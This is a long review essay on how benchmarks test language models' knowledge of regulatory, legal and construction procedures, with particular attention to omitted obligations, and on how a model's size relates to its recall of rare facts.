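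Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that a public benchmark may not match an institution's regulatory environment, and that banks need their own test sets before they put a system into use. Their employer, Prometeia, has experience validating AI applications in financial institutions, so it may benefit if banks take this advice, but the argument is still sound.

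### Anti-money-laundering and customer identification

Anti-money-laundering law consists largely of required steps, so it is well suited to testing whether a model leaves any out. Before a bank opens an account for a small company, it normally has to verify that the company exists, find out who ultimately owns or controls it, check those people's identities, and establish what the account is for. It must then monitor the account and report suspicious activity to a financial intelligence unit, the state agency that collects such reports. A tester could ask a model an open list question about this customer and measure the answer's obligation coverage.

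The tests that touch on these duties mostly don't measure whether a model knows them. CNFinBench covers customer identification and money laundering, but mainly through cases and multiple-choice questions. The EBA's published answers deal with anti-money-laundering law among many other subjects, so FinRegQA-EU may well contain relevant questions. But those questions name the provision, and Rakhmasari and colleagues report scores by regulator, not by topic.

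Other projects focus on detecting violations. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks chatbot conversations for breaches of financial regulation, and a benchmark that labels the type of violation in both the user's question and the answer. A detector like this looks for prohibited content, so it might well pass advice on opening a company account even if the advice doesn't mention identifying the company's owners.

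*OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) pairs rules with real cases. In one example, the rule is a passage of EU law about how quickly financial intelligence units should answer one another's requests for information, and the case is about the Dutch bank ING, which the dataset describes as slow to report suspicious transactions and to respond to such requests. The passage applies to state agencies, not banks, whose reporting duties come from other provisions. This is only one example, but an answer key with this kind of mistake would teach models to assign duties to the wrong actor, or reward them for doing so, which would undermine a test of required steps.

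*Governance at the Boundary* (2026) comes closest to testing the procedural steps themselves. It has a model play a bank's customer-identification analyst in a live chat, gives it a policy manual that governs the case, and records every action it takes. The record can reveal a check that the model skipped, but the manual already lists the checks the bank requires.

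## What do tests in law show?

Suppose someone loses a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The court enters judgment on 1 May 2026, and the person asks a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot says yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) gives all parties 60 days when one of them is a federal agency. The deadline is therefore 30 June. Under the 30-day rule it would have been 1 June, because 31 May is a Sunday. If the person asked in mid-June, the chatbot's answer would lead them to give up an appeal they could still file.

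Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, use this example to argue that checking whether a citation is real, or even relevant, isn't enough. They say a legal claim has warrant only if its source exists, supports the claim, applies to the client's jurisdiction and facts, was in force on the relevant date, and has the authority the answer gives it. The 30-day answer fails because it doesn't account for the fact in the client's case that triggers the longer period.

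The tests pair a question whose correct answer is 60 days with a nearly identical one about a case against a private company, where the correct answer is 30 days. A model that always says 30 or always says 60 gets only one of the two right. To get both right, it has to know what triggers the longer deadline.

Taranukhin and Shwartz have so far tested their scoring only on answers they wrote themselves. For each of six questions, they wrote one answer that states the usual rule, one with the proper conditions, and one refusal. All 18 answers passed the checks for a real and relevant source, but only 7 passed the check on whether the response suited the situation, for example by narrowing a claim or asking for a missing fact. The refusals failed only that check, since "I cannot provide legal advice" contains nothing false. An evaluation that only checked each claim against its source would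 have given these unhelpful refusals full marks.

The same people wrote and labeled the answers, so these numbers show that the labels can separate good answers from bad ones, but not how often real models fail. The approved answer about the private company mentions that certain motions filed after judgment postpone the start of the appeal period, but the approved answer about the Department of Veterans Affairs omits this.

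### From reciting rules to applying them

Older legal benchmarks would probably have missed the error. LegalBench (Guha et al., 2023) has 162 tasks, mostly scored against fixed answers. One group tests rule recall by asking the model to state the legal rule on some point. For the appeal example, such a question might ask how long a party has to appeal a federal civil judgment, and a grader would probably accept "30 days". This tests whether the model has learned the general rule, but gives little evidence of whether it will notice that a client falls under the exception.

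Newer tests tend to embed the rule in a case, and many replace the single right answer with an expert's list of what a good answer contains. These tests are better tests of legal work, but they make it harder to tell whether a model that fails didn't know the rule or misapplied it.

### Time limits

*LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on deadlines in Chinese law. In one task, the model reads the facts of a court case and decides whether a peremptory period has ended. A peremptory period is a fixed time after which a right, such as the right to cancel a contract, is permanently lost. In another task, the model decides whether the time limit for bringing a lawsuit has run out, which is harder because some events pause or restart the time limit. The model can answer yes, no or "cannot determine". Legal experts reviewed all 180 cases in the first task and all 109 in the second.

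The table compares these tasks with a simpler one, in which the model picks the number of days between two events in a case. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then with reasoning. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the last column, which uses F1.

| Model | Days between two events | Has the peremptory period ended? | Has the time to sue run out? |
|---|---|---|---|
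| GPT-5.4 | 98.2 → 98.0 | 59.4 → 69.4 | 60.5 → 70.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.8 → 98.6 | 77.2 → 74.4 | 83.0 → 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 → 98.2 | 62.8 → 64.4 | 67.7 → 64.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.7 → 77.6 | 62.2 → 57.2 | 77.1 → 69.4 |
| LegalOne-8B (trained for law) | 26.9 → 80.6 | 45.6 → 76.1 | 10.4 → 75.8 |

With reasoning, the three larger models counted days almost perfectly but still got a quarter to a third of the deadline questions wrong, so arithmetic is not the main problem. Because the prompt doesn't include the statute, a model has to recall how long the period is and what starts it. It also has to find the right dates in the facts.

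Li and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning helps consistently holds for the benchmark as a whole but not for the deadline tasks, where reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and LegalOne and lowered those of Gemini and Qwen. Qwen's score fell at least partly because 41 of its 180 responses on the peremptory periods hit the length limit before reaching an answer. It got 74.1% of the rest right. Gemini's smaller drop on the peremptory periods (2.8 points on 180 cases) could easily be chance.

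For questions on peremptory periods, legal experts wrote a prompt that told Qwen to find the law in force, the length of the period and its starting point, and then to compare the dates. Qwen's answers were 70% shorter than with open-ended reasoning and scored about as well.

LexKairos names the time limit in every question, so it doesn't test whether a model would warn a client about a deadline unprompted. A model that scored 100% might still help a tenant draft a letter without mentioning that their right to cancel the lease ends on Friday.

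Another of its tasks, naming the version of a statute in force on a given date, gives direct evidence on omission and commission. When GPT-5.4 named the right statute but the wrong version, it left out the version label in 60% of cases and added a label where none belonged in 8%. With reasoning, those shares were 30% and 19%. Reasoning changed LegalOne's shares from 1% missing and 53% added to 50% missing and 18% added. GPT-5.4's accuracy barely changed (60.0% to 58.6%), so its omissions fell without any sign that it knew more. LegalOne's accuracy nearly doubled, to 47.1%. A test that counted only omissions would have made GPT-5.4 look better with reasoning and LegalOne look much worse.

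### Classes of procedural error

The correct deadline can depend on which version of a law applies. China's general time limit for civil claims is three years, but it was two under older law. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the outdated two-year answer as an example of one of its five classes of procedural error. Its full scheme has 27 classes, 19 for errors about the law or the facts and 8 for errors in how an agent works, such as misreading a search result.

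| Class | What goes wrong | Example from Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Wrong court | Sending a case to a basic-level court when the sum in dispute is too large for it |
| Period | Wrong deadline or time limit | Giving 10 days to appeal a civil judgment instead of 15 |
| Procedural step | Steps missing, out of order or wrongly described | Saying that a party must sue before it can ask a court to freeze assets |
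| Procedural outcome | Wrong kind of ruling | Rejecting the claim on its merits when the court should dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction |
| Appeal | Wrong route for challenging a decision | Advising a lawsuit when the client must first ask for an administrative review |

The scheme's example of an error in procedural steps invents an obligation, and its example for appeals omits a compulsory step. The classes therefore sort errors by subject, not by whether the answer adds something false or leaves something out. A separate class covers omitted exceptions, but only those that would decide the outcome. The 30-day answer in the appeal example could belong in that class or in the one for periods.

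The benchmark has 3,414 questions on Chinese law. Most of the 18 agents that Zhou and colleagues tested could look up statutes and similar cases while they worked. A model judge then checked the full record of each agent's work against a list of possible errors. It found at least one error in 89.0% of runs by the best agent (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 98.7% of runs by the worst. Counting only errors about the law or the facts, the range was 87.5% to 94.4%. A typical run had errors in about 30% of the legal classes that applied to the question.

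Errors were slightly more common in procedural fields. About 95% of runs on criminal procedure contained a legal error, compared with 93% in civil law, 79% in constitutional law and 65% in legal theory. Zhou and colleagues explain that procedural questions call for exact provisions, deadlines and steps, which gives a model more chances to make a mistake. The small gap between criminal procedure and civil law suggests that models have the same difficulty with detailed rules in general.

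These rates are weak evidence of how models perform in everyday use. Zhou and colleagues kept only multiple-choice questions that six screening models got wrong in all four attempts. Counting runs with at least one error also magnifies mistakes by the judge, which agreed with human experts on 86.9% of its decisions. If the judge raised a false alarm on only 5% of checks, and an answer needed 15 checks, it would find at least one error in 1 − 0.95^15 = 54% of flawless answers. The same problem affects the finding that 68% of correct answers to objective questions contained at least one legal error in their reasoning.

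Procedural errors also tend to occur together. A run with a wrong time limit was 2.8 times as likely as the average run to also give a wrong route of appeal, and a run with a wrong step was 2.6 times as likely to have a wrong procedural outcome. Zhou and colleagues suspect a shared cause, such as a misunderstanding of the procedure as a whole. But they calculated these figures over all questions, including many that don't involve deadlines or appeals. Procedural errors can only occur together on questions about procedure, so some of the clustering would appear even if the errors were unrelated.

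### Procedure in an expert's rubric

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 open-ended tasks in law and finance, written by 182 professionals and each graded on 10 to 30 weighted criteria. About half of the legal tasks take the point of view of someone without legal expertise. On the full set, the best models of late 2025 earned 50% of the available points in law and 51% in finance. On the hardest tasks, they earned 37% in law and 39% in finance.

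Each criterion in the law half of the benchmark belongs to one of eight categories. One of them, "Procedural Correctness", covers deadlines, document structure, and local procedural rules. The finance half has no such category, so it has no score for required steps. Its closest category covers the disclosure of risks and regulatory issues.

Procedure can play a small part in a legal test. In one published task, a lawyer in New Hampshire asks how to defend a client charged with wiretapping for recording a police officer. Only one of the 23 criteria belongs to Procedural Correctness. It says the answer should argue that the indictment fails if it doesn't allege that the client knowingly broke the law, and it carries 9 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. Another criterion deducts points for bringing up other pretrial motions or defenses, such as a motion to suppress evidence, so the expert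 evidently wanted the right procedural move rather than a list of all of them.

GPT-5 beat Grok 4 Fast Reasoning by more than 10% on Procedural Correctness. That gap was wider than on the hard legal tasks overall, where GPT-5 scored 0.377 and Grok 0.325. But Grok led by a large margin in the category for legal and ethical risk, which rewards warnings, disclaimers and stated limitations. So a model that warns users more thoroughly may still be worse at telling them what to do. Across the benchmark, models did relatively well at following instructions and giving practical advice, and worse on correctness and showing their reasoning.

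The category scores give partial credit to answers that omit the subject entirely. To compare categories, Akyürek and colleagues rescale each score so that 0 means the answer commits every listed error and meets no positive criterion. Suppose a category has two positive criteria worth 10 and 8 points and one error that costs 6. An answer that says nothing about the subject gets 0 points, which rescales to (0 + 6) / (18 + 6) = 25%. In categories with many listed errors, an empty answer scores even higher. The overall scores don't have this problem, since an empty answer gets 0.

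### Consultations, analysis and drafting

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests three parts of a Chinese lawyer's work, with 60 consultations with members of the public, 750 case analyses and 40 legal documents to draft. In the consultations, clients tell their stories vaguely or emotionally and leave out facts that decide the case. For example, a client may claim to have been defrauded when the facts don't amount to fraud in criminal law. The rubric gives points for asking about each missing fact. *LexAgentHallu* took some of its questions from *PLAWBENCH*, so the two benchmarks aren't fully independent.

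GPT-5.2 earned 79.6% of the points for consultations, and the median score among the 24 models was about 63%. These scores are higher than one might expect from *LexPilot* and *DLawBench*, where models also had to draw out missing facts, but the three benchmarks score different things.

Shi and colleagues then sorted the errors of six models into 12 types. Some concern facts, such as misjudging causes or losing track of the order of events. Others concern evidence, questions that miss the core of the dispute, and weak links between the advice and the legal procedure that should follow. They report which types each model showed but not how often, so we can't tell which types are most common. Their main conclusion is that models write fluent replies but often give advice before confirming the facts it depends on.

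The case analyses come closer to measuring what a model leaves out. A model earns separate points for the conclusion, the facts, the reasoning and the statutes, and it earns the statute points by citing the provisions the experts listed.

| Model | Conclusion | Facts | Reasoning | Statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.8% | 83.6% | 65.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.9% | 88.3% | 60.4% | 48.6% |
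| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.0% | 77.8% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 67.5% | 91.0% | 62.8% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 86.2% | 60.3% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o | 54.8% | 67.9% | 34.5% | 15.8% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest statute score of the 24 models, and the median was about 41%. All six models in the error analysis left out core statutes at least sometimes. A model may know and apply a rule without citing it, but a client needs the citation to check the advice. The GPT models also cited repealed or outdated statutes, which is consistent with the trouble models had with versions in *LexKairos*.

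Drafting tasks test whether a model raises a problem that nobody asked about. A client may have no right to sue, or may have chosen the wrong court, and a competent lawyer would say so before writing anything. Shi and colleagues found that models, particularly those from DeepSeek and Kimi, tended to write the document anyway, which they call "blind compliance". They also blame it for low scores on documents for plaintiffs, where GPT-5 earned 61.1%, compared with 76.0% on documents for defendants. Plaintiffs' documents may also be harder to write, because the lawyer has to build the claim from scratch rather than answer an existing one. Of the legal tests, drafting is the closest to what probably happened at Purolea, where an AI agent wrote the documents that the owner requested. The sample is small, though, with only 40 drafting tasks.

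### Judging documents against the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives models the law with the question, whereas most of the tests above require them to recall it or look it up. A small GPT model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software for scoring credit or monitoring exams. Each excerpt concerns one article of the Act, on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, or accuracy and security. The tested model reads the article, a description of the system and the excerpt, then rates from 1 to 5 how likely the system is to comply.

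*AIReg-Bench* therefore tests whether models can apply duties, not whether they can recall them. None of its questions are about which articles apply to a system or whether the Act covers it. A developer who didn't know that high-risk systems need human oversight would not know to give the model the article that requires it. *LaborBench*, which tests knowledge of unemployment insurance law in US states, puts more weight on finding the right rule.

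When given the article, the best models agreed closely with the median rating of three legal experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the median on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts (weighted kappa 0.86), and GPT-5 did almost as well (0.85). The weakest of the ten models, o3 mini, reached 0.62. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

The o3 mini model was often more lenient than the experts, giving a higher compliance rating on 54.2% of the excerpts and a lower one on only 1.7%. One possible reason is that a document can breach the Act by omitting something, and model judges often miss omissions. The published ratings can't confirm this because they don't separate missing elements from faulty ones. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh and critical made it less lenient but worsened its agreement with the experts on every other measure.

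The experts agreed only moderately (Krippendorff's alpha 0.65). One of the six was consistently strict and another consistently lenient, and without those two alpha rises to 0.79. On one excerpt about credit scoring, the three ratings were 1, 5 and 5. Marino and colleagues note that no court had yet interpreted the Act and that the technical standards meant to spell out its duties were unfinished.

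## What do tests in construction show?

Building codes set technical limits, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, but construction law also prescribes procedures. In most places, an owner needs a permit before work starts, an inspector has to see certain work before the builder covers it up, the contractor needs a safety plan, and an official has to approve the finished building before people move in.

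Canada's national building code puts its technical requirements in Division B and its procedures, the administrative provisions for applying and enforcing the code, in Division C (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering*). Most users work mainly with Division B. Likewise, almost all the questions researchers use to test language models on construction concern technical limits.

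### Fire safety in Hong Kong

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire safety code. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and two architects and a fire engineer corrected them. Two of these experts then reviewed each question, and both had to accept it. The final set had 400 multiple-choice and 100 open-ended questions, mostly on technical matters such as escape routes, fire-resisting construction, sprinklers and alarms.

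On the multiple-choice questions, the proprietary models scored between 79.5% and 90%, and the open ones between 66% and 79%. Registered architects and fire engineers then rated the open-ended answers of four models, one of them with and without its reasoning mode. They rated each answer's accuracy by choosing the description that fitted it best, which gave it a score of 100% if it was fully accurate, 90% if it had a minor slip, 60% if it omitted critical information, 30% if it contained fabricated content, and 0% if it misunderstood the rule.

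| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended, accuracy | Open-ended, clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0% | 65.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 89.3% | 64.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5% | 61.9% | 69.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5% | 57.4% | 67.2% |

The accuracy ratings are not the share of answers that were right, so the gap of 18 to 27 points needs careful interpretation. A model would average 60% if every answer left out something critical, but also if half its answers were good (90%) and half were fabrications (30%). Qiu and colleagues report that most answers had major problems, but not how often the raters chose each description. We therefore can't calculate an omission rate, even though their rubric is one of the few in which omission is a separate fault.

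Lucky guesses explain only about 5 points of the gap. If a model knows a share K of the answers and picks at random among four options for the rest, it scores K + (1 − K)/4. Opus's 86% therefore implies K = (0.86 − 0.25)/0.75 = 81%, which is still 15 points above its accuracy rating.

The answer options probably help more. In one question, an office tenant wants to shorten the escape route by sending people through a locked room that holds paper and solvents. Three of the four options keep the route through that room, and the fourth avoids it. A sensible person who had never read the fire code would get this right. One of the open-ended questions describes a restaurant for 80 people whose main exit door swings inward, and asks whether this is acceptable and what has to change. A complete answer must include the threshold (more than 30 people), the outward swing, a door that opens without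 a key, and a vestibule if the door would otherwise block the sidewalk.

Multiple-choice scores therefore overstate how much information a builder would get by simply asking the model. The effect should be stronger for procedural duties, because an option that mentions a permit gives the model a cue to consider it.

Some features of the study may have lowered the ratings. The prompt called for concise answers of at most 512 tokens, which makes a model more likely to leave things out. Some raters became more skeptical after learning that an AI system had written the text. The experts also disagreed so strongly about 32 of the 100 open-ended questions that Qiu and colleagues dropped them, and they agreed only moderately on the other 68 (an intraclass correlation of about 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

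Reasoning modes brought no significant gain. Gemini's multiple-choice score rose by 0.75 points, or three questions out of 400, and its accuracy rating by 2.2 points. DeepSeek's multiple-choice score rose by 2.75 points while using more than six times as many tokens. Reasoning helps a model apply a rule it already has, as in the word-list experiments, but a model can't derive the number 30 for the restaurant door by reasoning.

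Qiu and colleagues also ran the multiple-choice questions with a prompt that didn't mention Hong Kong. Scores fell in 12 of the 14 model settings, and Opus dropped from 86% to 81.25%. People who ask about their own building may well forget to say where it is, even though the location decides which code applies.

### Where scores fall in AECBench

*AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers much more of the field, with 4,800 questions in 23 tasks on Chinese building practice. Engineers wrote most of the questions, and the rest came from licensing exams. The tasks are sorted into five levels: memorization, understanding, reasoning, calculation and application. The table shows some of the tasks, with scores out of 100 for nine models that were current in early 2025.

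| Level | Task | Average of nine models | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | Match a term to its definition | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Memorization | Name the code that an excerpt comes from | 74 | 87 | 67 |
| Understanding | Interpret a provision written as text | 69 | 84 | 60 |
| Understanding | Interpret a provision written as a table | 45 | 63 | 44 |
| Reasoning | Choose a design measure, rule in text | 69 | 83 | 61 |
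| Reasoning | Choose a design measure, rule in a table | 41 | 54 | 40 |
| Calculation | Architectural and structural calculations | 48 | 79 | 40 |
| Application | Find why a design breaks the code | 39 | 52 | 43 |
| Application | Write a structural design report | 32 | 44 | 24 |

Liang and colleagues describe a decline from level to level, but the results fit that only roughly, since models did as well at reasoning from a rule in the text as at interpreting one. At both levels, scores were lower when the rule was in a table, by 24 and 28 points. When an expert rewrote the relevant table as sentences and added them to the prompt, the average score rose from 45% to 99% for interpreting tables and from 41% to 87% for design measures. The models could evidently use these rules when given them as sentences, but had not learned them.

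One question about tables shows how a model can miss a condition. The task is to find the minimum thickness of concrete over the steel in a beam made of weak concrete in a certain environment. The table gives 35 mm, and a note underneath adds 5 mm for weak concrete, so the answer is 40 mm. The model in the example chose 30 mm without the table, but found both the value and the note when it had the table.

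Models scored poorly on the application tasks, which are closer to real work. Finding why a design breaks the code is a multiple-choice task with four options, so 39% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In the design reports, models sometimes made mistakes about things they seemed to know. When asked directly, one model correctly gave 6 degrees as the design earthquake intensity for a district of Wuhan, but it wrote 7 in a full report on a building there. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it, though a single district is weak evidence.

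The report scores are also less certain than the rest. DeepSeek-R1 graded the reports, including its own, and Liang and colleagues found that model judges overrate bad documents. The models gave an average of 4.25 out of 10 to documents that human experts scored from 0 to 2.

*AECBench* tests little knowledge of procedure. One task is to compare bids with a buyer's specification, which is a step in procurement, but no task is devoted to permits, inspections or safety plans. The questions from licensing exams may include a few on these topics.

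### Answering from the code and turning it into software

Aqib and colleagues wanted to build a system that answers questions about the Canadian code. They gave images of its pages to a small model, which wrote 1,436 sets, each with a passage, a question and an answer. They prompted it to avoid tables, the part of a code that caused the most trouble in *AECBench*.

They then tested the two halves of the system separately. Elasticsearch, a keyword search engine, narrowly did best of six search methods. When each method returned one passage, Elasticsearch's results scored 0.845 for similarity to the correct passage, and the weakest method's scored 0.81. To test the other half, they gave six models of 1 to 24 billion parameters the right passage and had them answer 445 questions, before and after extra training on the code. Training raised the word overlap between Llama 3.1-8B's answers and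 the reference answers from 0.33 to 0.52. For Mistral Small, the best model, it rose from 0.65 to 0.69.

About 94% of the reference answers mostly repeat the wording of their passage, so the training may have taught the models to copy more than to understand. Word overlap is also poor at detecting omissions. One reference answer, about 118 words long, lists what a parking space for disabled people needs, including its width, an access aisle, a firm and level surface, and a sign. An answer that left out the surface requirement would lose seven of those words, or 6% of its score on a measure that counts recovered words. Qiu and colleagues compared four similar automatic measures with their experts' ratings, and none correlated significantly with accuracy.

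Aqib and colleagues never ran the search and the answering model together, so we don't know what happens when the search misses a passage. They also tested no model without the passage, and every question names its subject. They don't break down the results by division, so we can't tell whether models handle the administrative provisions worse than the technical ones.

Automated code compliance software checks a digital model of a building against the rules, but someone first has to translate each rule into a program. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to draft outlines of these programs from Singapore's building regulations. An outline contains the names and arrangement of the functions the program needs, but the functions are empty.

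On 68 test rules, the small trained model's outlines needed 22.2 edits on average to match those from a real project. Five larger models were first shown one or two similar examples. The best of them, GLM-4.7, needed 23.7 edits, and Claude Opus 4.5 needed at least 34.5. The small model had an advantage because it had trained on 664 other rules from the same project and learned how the project names and structures them. Programmers can reasonably structure the same rule in different ways, so some of the edits to the larger models' outlines may not reflect errors.

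A good outline can still lead to a wrong check. Under one rule, no point in an apartment may be more than 20 meters from its entrance door. An outline with a function for measuring that distance would match the reference even if a programmer later filled in 25 meters or forgot an exception. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish whether the outlines represent the regulations correctly and completely.

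Shi and colleagues also report more about invented content than about omissions. A second stage of training, which rewarded outlines that matched the reference, cut the average number of invented functions and classes from 21.6 to 18.6. A measure of how much of the reference an outline recovers stayed at 0.84. In one example the second stage restored a missing component, but they didn't count omissions across the test set as they did inventions.

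The rules they show as examples concern distances and widths. *Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (2026) also deals with the geometry of fire safety. This focus makes sense for software that reads building models, which usually record a door's width but not whether an inspector has approved the door.

### Permits, inspections and safety plans

No published benchmark appears to test whether models know which permits, inspections or sign-offs a project needs. *MMArch* (2026), a benchmark on architectural figures, groups earlier tests in the field into drawing reading, professional knowledge and documents, and project workflows. Questions about permits would fit under professional knowledge, but the building-code tests in that group mostly cover technical content.

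The workflow test, *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026), is separate from the similarly named *AECBench*. It gave AI agents 196 tasks with real drawings and specifications from public projects, into which experts planted errors such as broken cross-references. In 36 of the tasks, the agent reviews a submittal, a document that a contractor sends in for approval before using a product. This is a real procedural step, but the task starts after the submittal has arrived, so an agent could do it perfectly without knowing that the contractor had to send one. The other eight types of task concern the drawings and specifications.

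Contracts also impose procedures, such as giving notice of a claim within a fixed time. In *Benchmarking international construction contract knowledge of large language models*, Xia, Chen and colleagues tested 14 models with 1,131 questions on memorizing, understanding and applying contract knowledge. Because these duties come from an agreement between the parties, a model could know them well without knowing what the building authority requires.

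Safety exams come closest to testing regulatory procedure. *Responsible AI in Construction Safety* (Sammour, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on 385 multiple-choice questions from three US certification exams for safety professionals. The questions came from non-public question banks, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. GPT-3.5 answered 73.8% correctly and GPT-4o 84.6%, both above the exam board's benchmark. Changing the prompt and the required output format shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by up to 7.9% and GPT-3.5's by up to 13.5%.

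Each of the exams' seven subject areas has 55 questions. One area covers law, ethics and risk management, including the legal requirements for workplace safety. Others include the steps of an incident investigation and the components of an emergency response plan. The models' weak areas included emergency response and fire prevention, as well as science and mathematics. Two safety experts helped to classify the errors on the hardest questions as lack of knowledge, flawed reasoning, memory problems or wrong calculations.

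These models are old, and current ones would almost certainly score higher. The exam format is a more lasting problem, as the Hong Kong results suggest. An exam question about the contents of an emergency plan assumes that the site needs one, but a small contractor who asks a chatbot how to organize a demolition may not know this.

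## Do larger models omit less?

A larger model would probably mention more of the steps required for a regulated job such as a demolition, but nobody seems to have published a test that runs several sizes of one model on the same obligation inventory and compares their coverage. Most of the evidence concerns general facts, such as scholarly references and founding dates. Larger models know many more of the rarely mentioned facts, but even the largest often give only part of an answer.

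### Why models learn rare facts last

A model's training text contains far more facts than the model can store separately, so many of the facts it learns share the same parameters (researchers call this superposition). When the model retrieves one fact, others stored in the same parameters add noise.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) treat recall as a problem of signal and noise. A fact's signal grows with the number of times it appeared in training. The noise shrinks as the model grows, roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions the model can use for facts, so four times as many dimensions roughly halve the noise. The model can recall a fact once its signal exceeds the noise. Even a small model can therefore recall facts that appear often in training, but only a large one can recall rare facts.

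To test this, Smith and colleagues asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million works in a public index, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked whether each reference existed and had the right details. Smith co-founded that service, so his colleagues compared it with human reviewers, who agreed with it 94% of the time. The score for each topic, from 0 to 1, combines accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the scores follow an S-shaped curve:

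quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with a million works, the sum is 2.73 + 2.76 − 5.19 = 0.30, which gives a quality of 0.57. For a topic with a hundred works, the sum is −1.54 and the quality is 0.18. A model ten times larger would score 0.86 on the popular topic and 0.49 on the obscure one, which is still below the smaller model's 0.57 on the popular topic.

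The curve explains 60% of the variation in the scores. Models of the same size differed by up to 0.23, presumably because of their training. The larger Llama 3.1 model also recalled less cited papers. The papers it recalled correctly had a median of 806 citations at 405 billion parameters, compared with 2,419 for the 8 billion version. The smallest models made up references when they could not recall real ones. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same 1971 book with different years. A compliance checklist from such a model could look complete but omit most obligations.

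The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.90 on climate change but 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters, roughly 30 times as many as DeepSeek, to reach 0.90 on rural school dropout. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and both figures are far outside the range of model sizes used in the fit. Rural school dropout was hard partly because it is a rare topic and partly because ten references are almost a third of the 32 works in the index.

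### Each fact needs its own mentions

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the share of correct answers. Model size explained 91% of the variation, partly because Li sorted the questions by the size of the model that first got them right and dropped those that a smaller model answered and a larger one missed. Scores on SimpleQA, a factual benchmark he didn't build, tracked size about as closely, but he had them for only ten models.

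Increasing model size helped most with moderately obscure facts. A tenfold increase in size added 7 points on the easiest of the seven tiers, 30 points on the fourth and 2 points on the hardest. If regulation follows the same pattern, a larger model would help most with moderately obscure duties, and little with the most obscure ones or with widely discussed ones, such as verifying a bank customer's identity.

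Newer models of a given size knew hardly more than older ones. Li estimated a gain of 0.13 points a month, which could be chance, while scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a fixed size. He argues that better training can pack reasoning skills into fewer parameters, but not facts that nothing else implies. In his terms, a procedural obligation such as the 60-day appeal period would mostly be a fact, although he calls reasoning skills "procedural". Other duties are easier to guess. A model that was not trained on a country's banking law could still infer that banks there have to identify their customers, because banks elsewhere do.

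A second finding in Li's data matters more for exceptions. Models identified the names of the best-known bridges, museums and similar entities correctly 73% of the time, but their founding years only 47% of the time. For the most obscure ones, the gap was 4 points. People mention a famous bridge thousands of times without saying when it opened, so its fame helps models learn its name but hardly helps them learn the year. By analogy, whether a model knows a particular exception in drug manufacturing rules or the GDPR depends on how often the training text states that exception, and the total volume of writing about the field is a poor guide.

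Refusals can also lower a model's score, because Li counts them as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51% and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%, but on one of the harder tiers Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet declined only 15%. Li adopted this scoring after two outside readers found that an earlier version had not scored the tiers as described, and that its size estimates for commercial models depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers.

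### Stored facts that a model can't produce

A larger model may store a duty but not recall it when a user needs it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a paper by researchers at Google and the Technion, measures storage and recall separately, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of another group.

To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage up to the point where Paterson's name appears. The model had to either complete the sentence or answer a question after the passage. They counted the fact as stored if the model got most of eight attempts right on either task. They switched reasoning off for this part because a model might otherwise work out an answer it had not stored.

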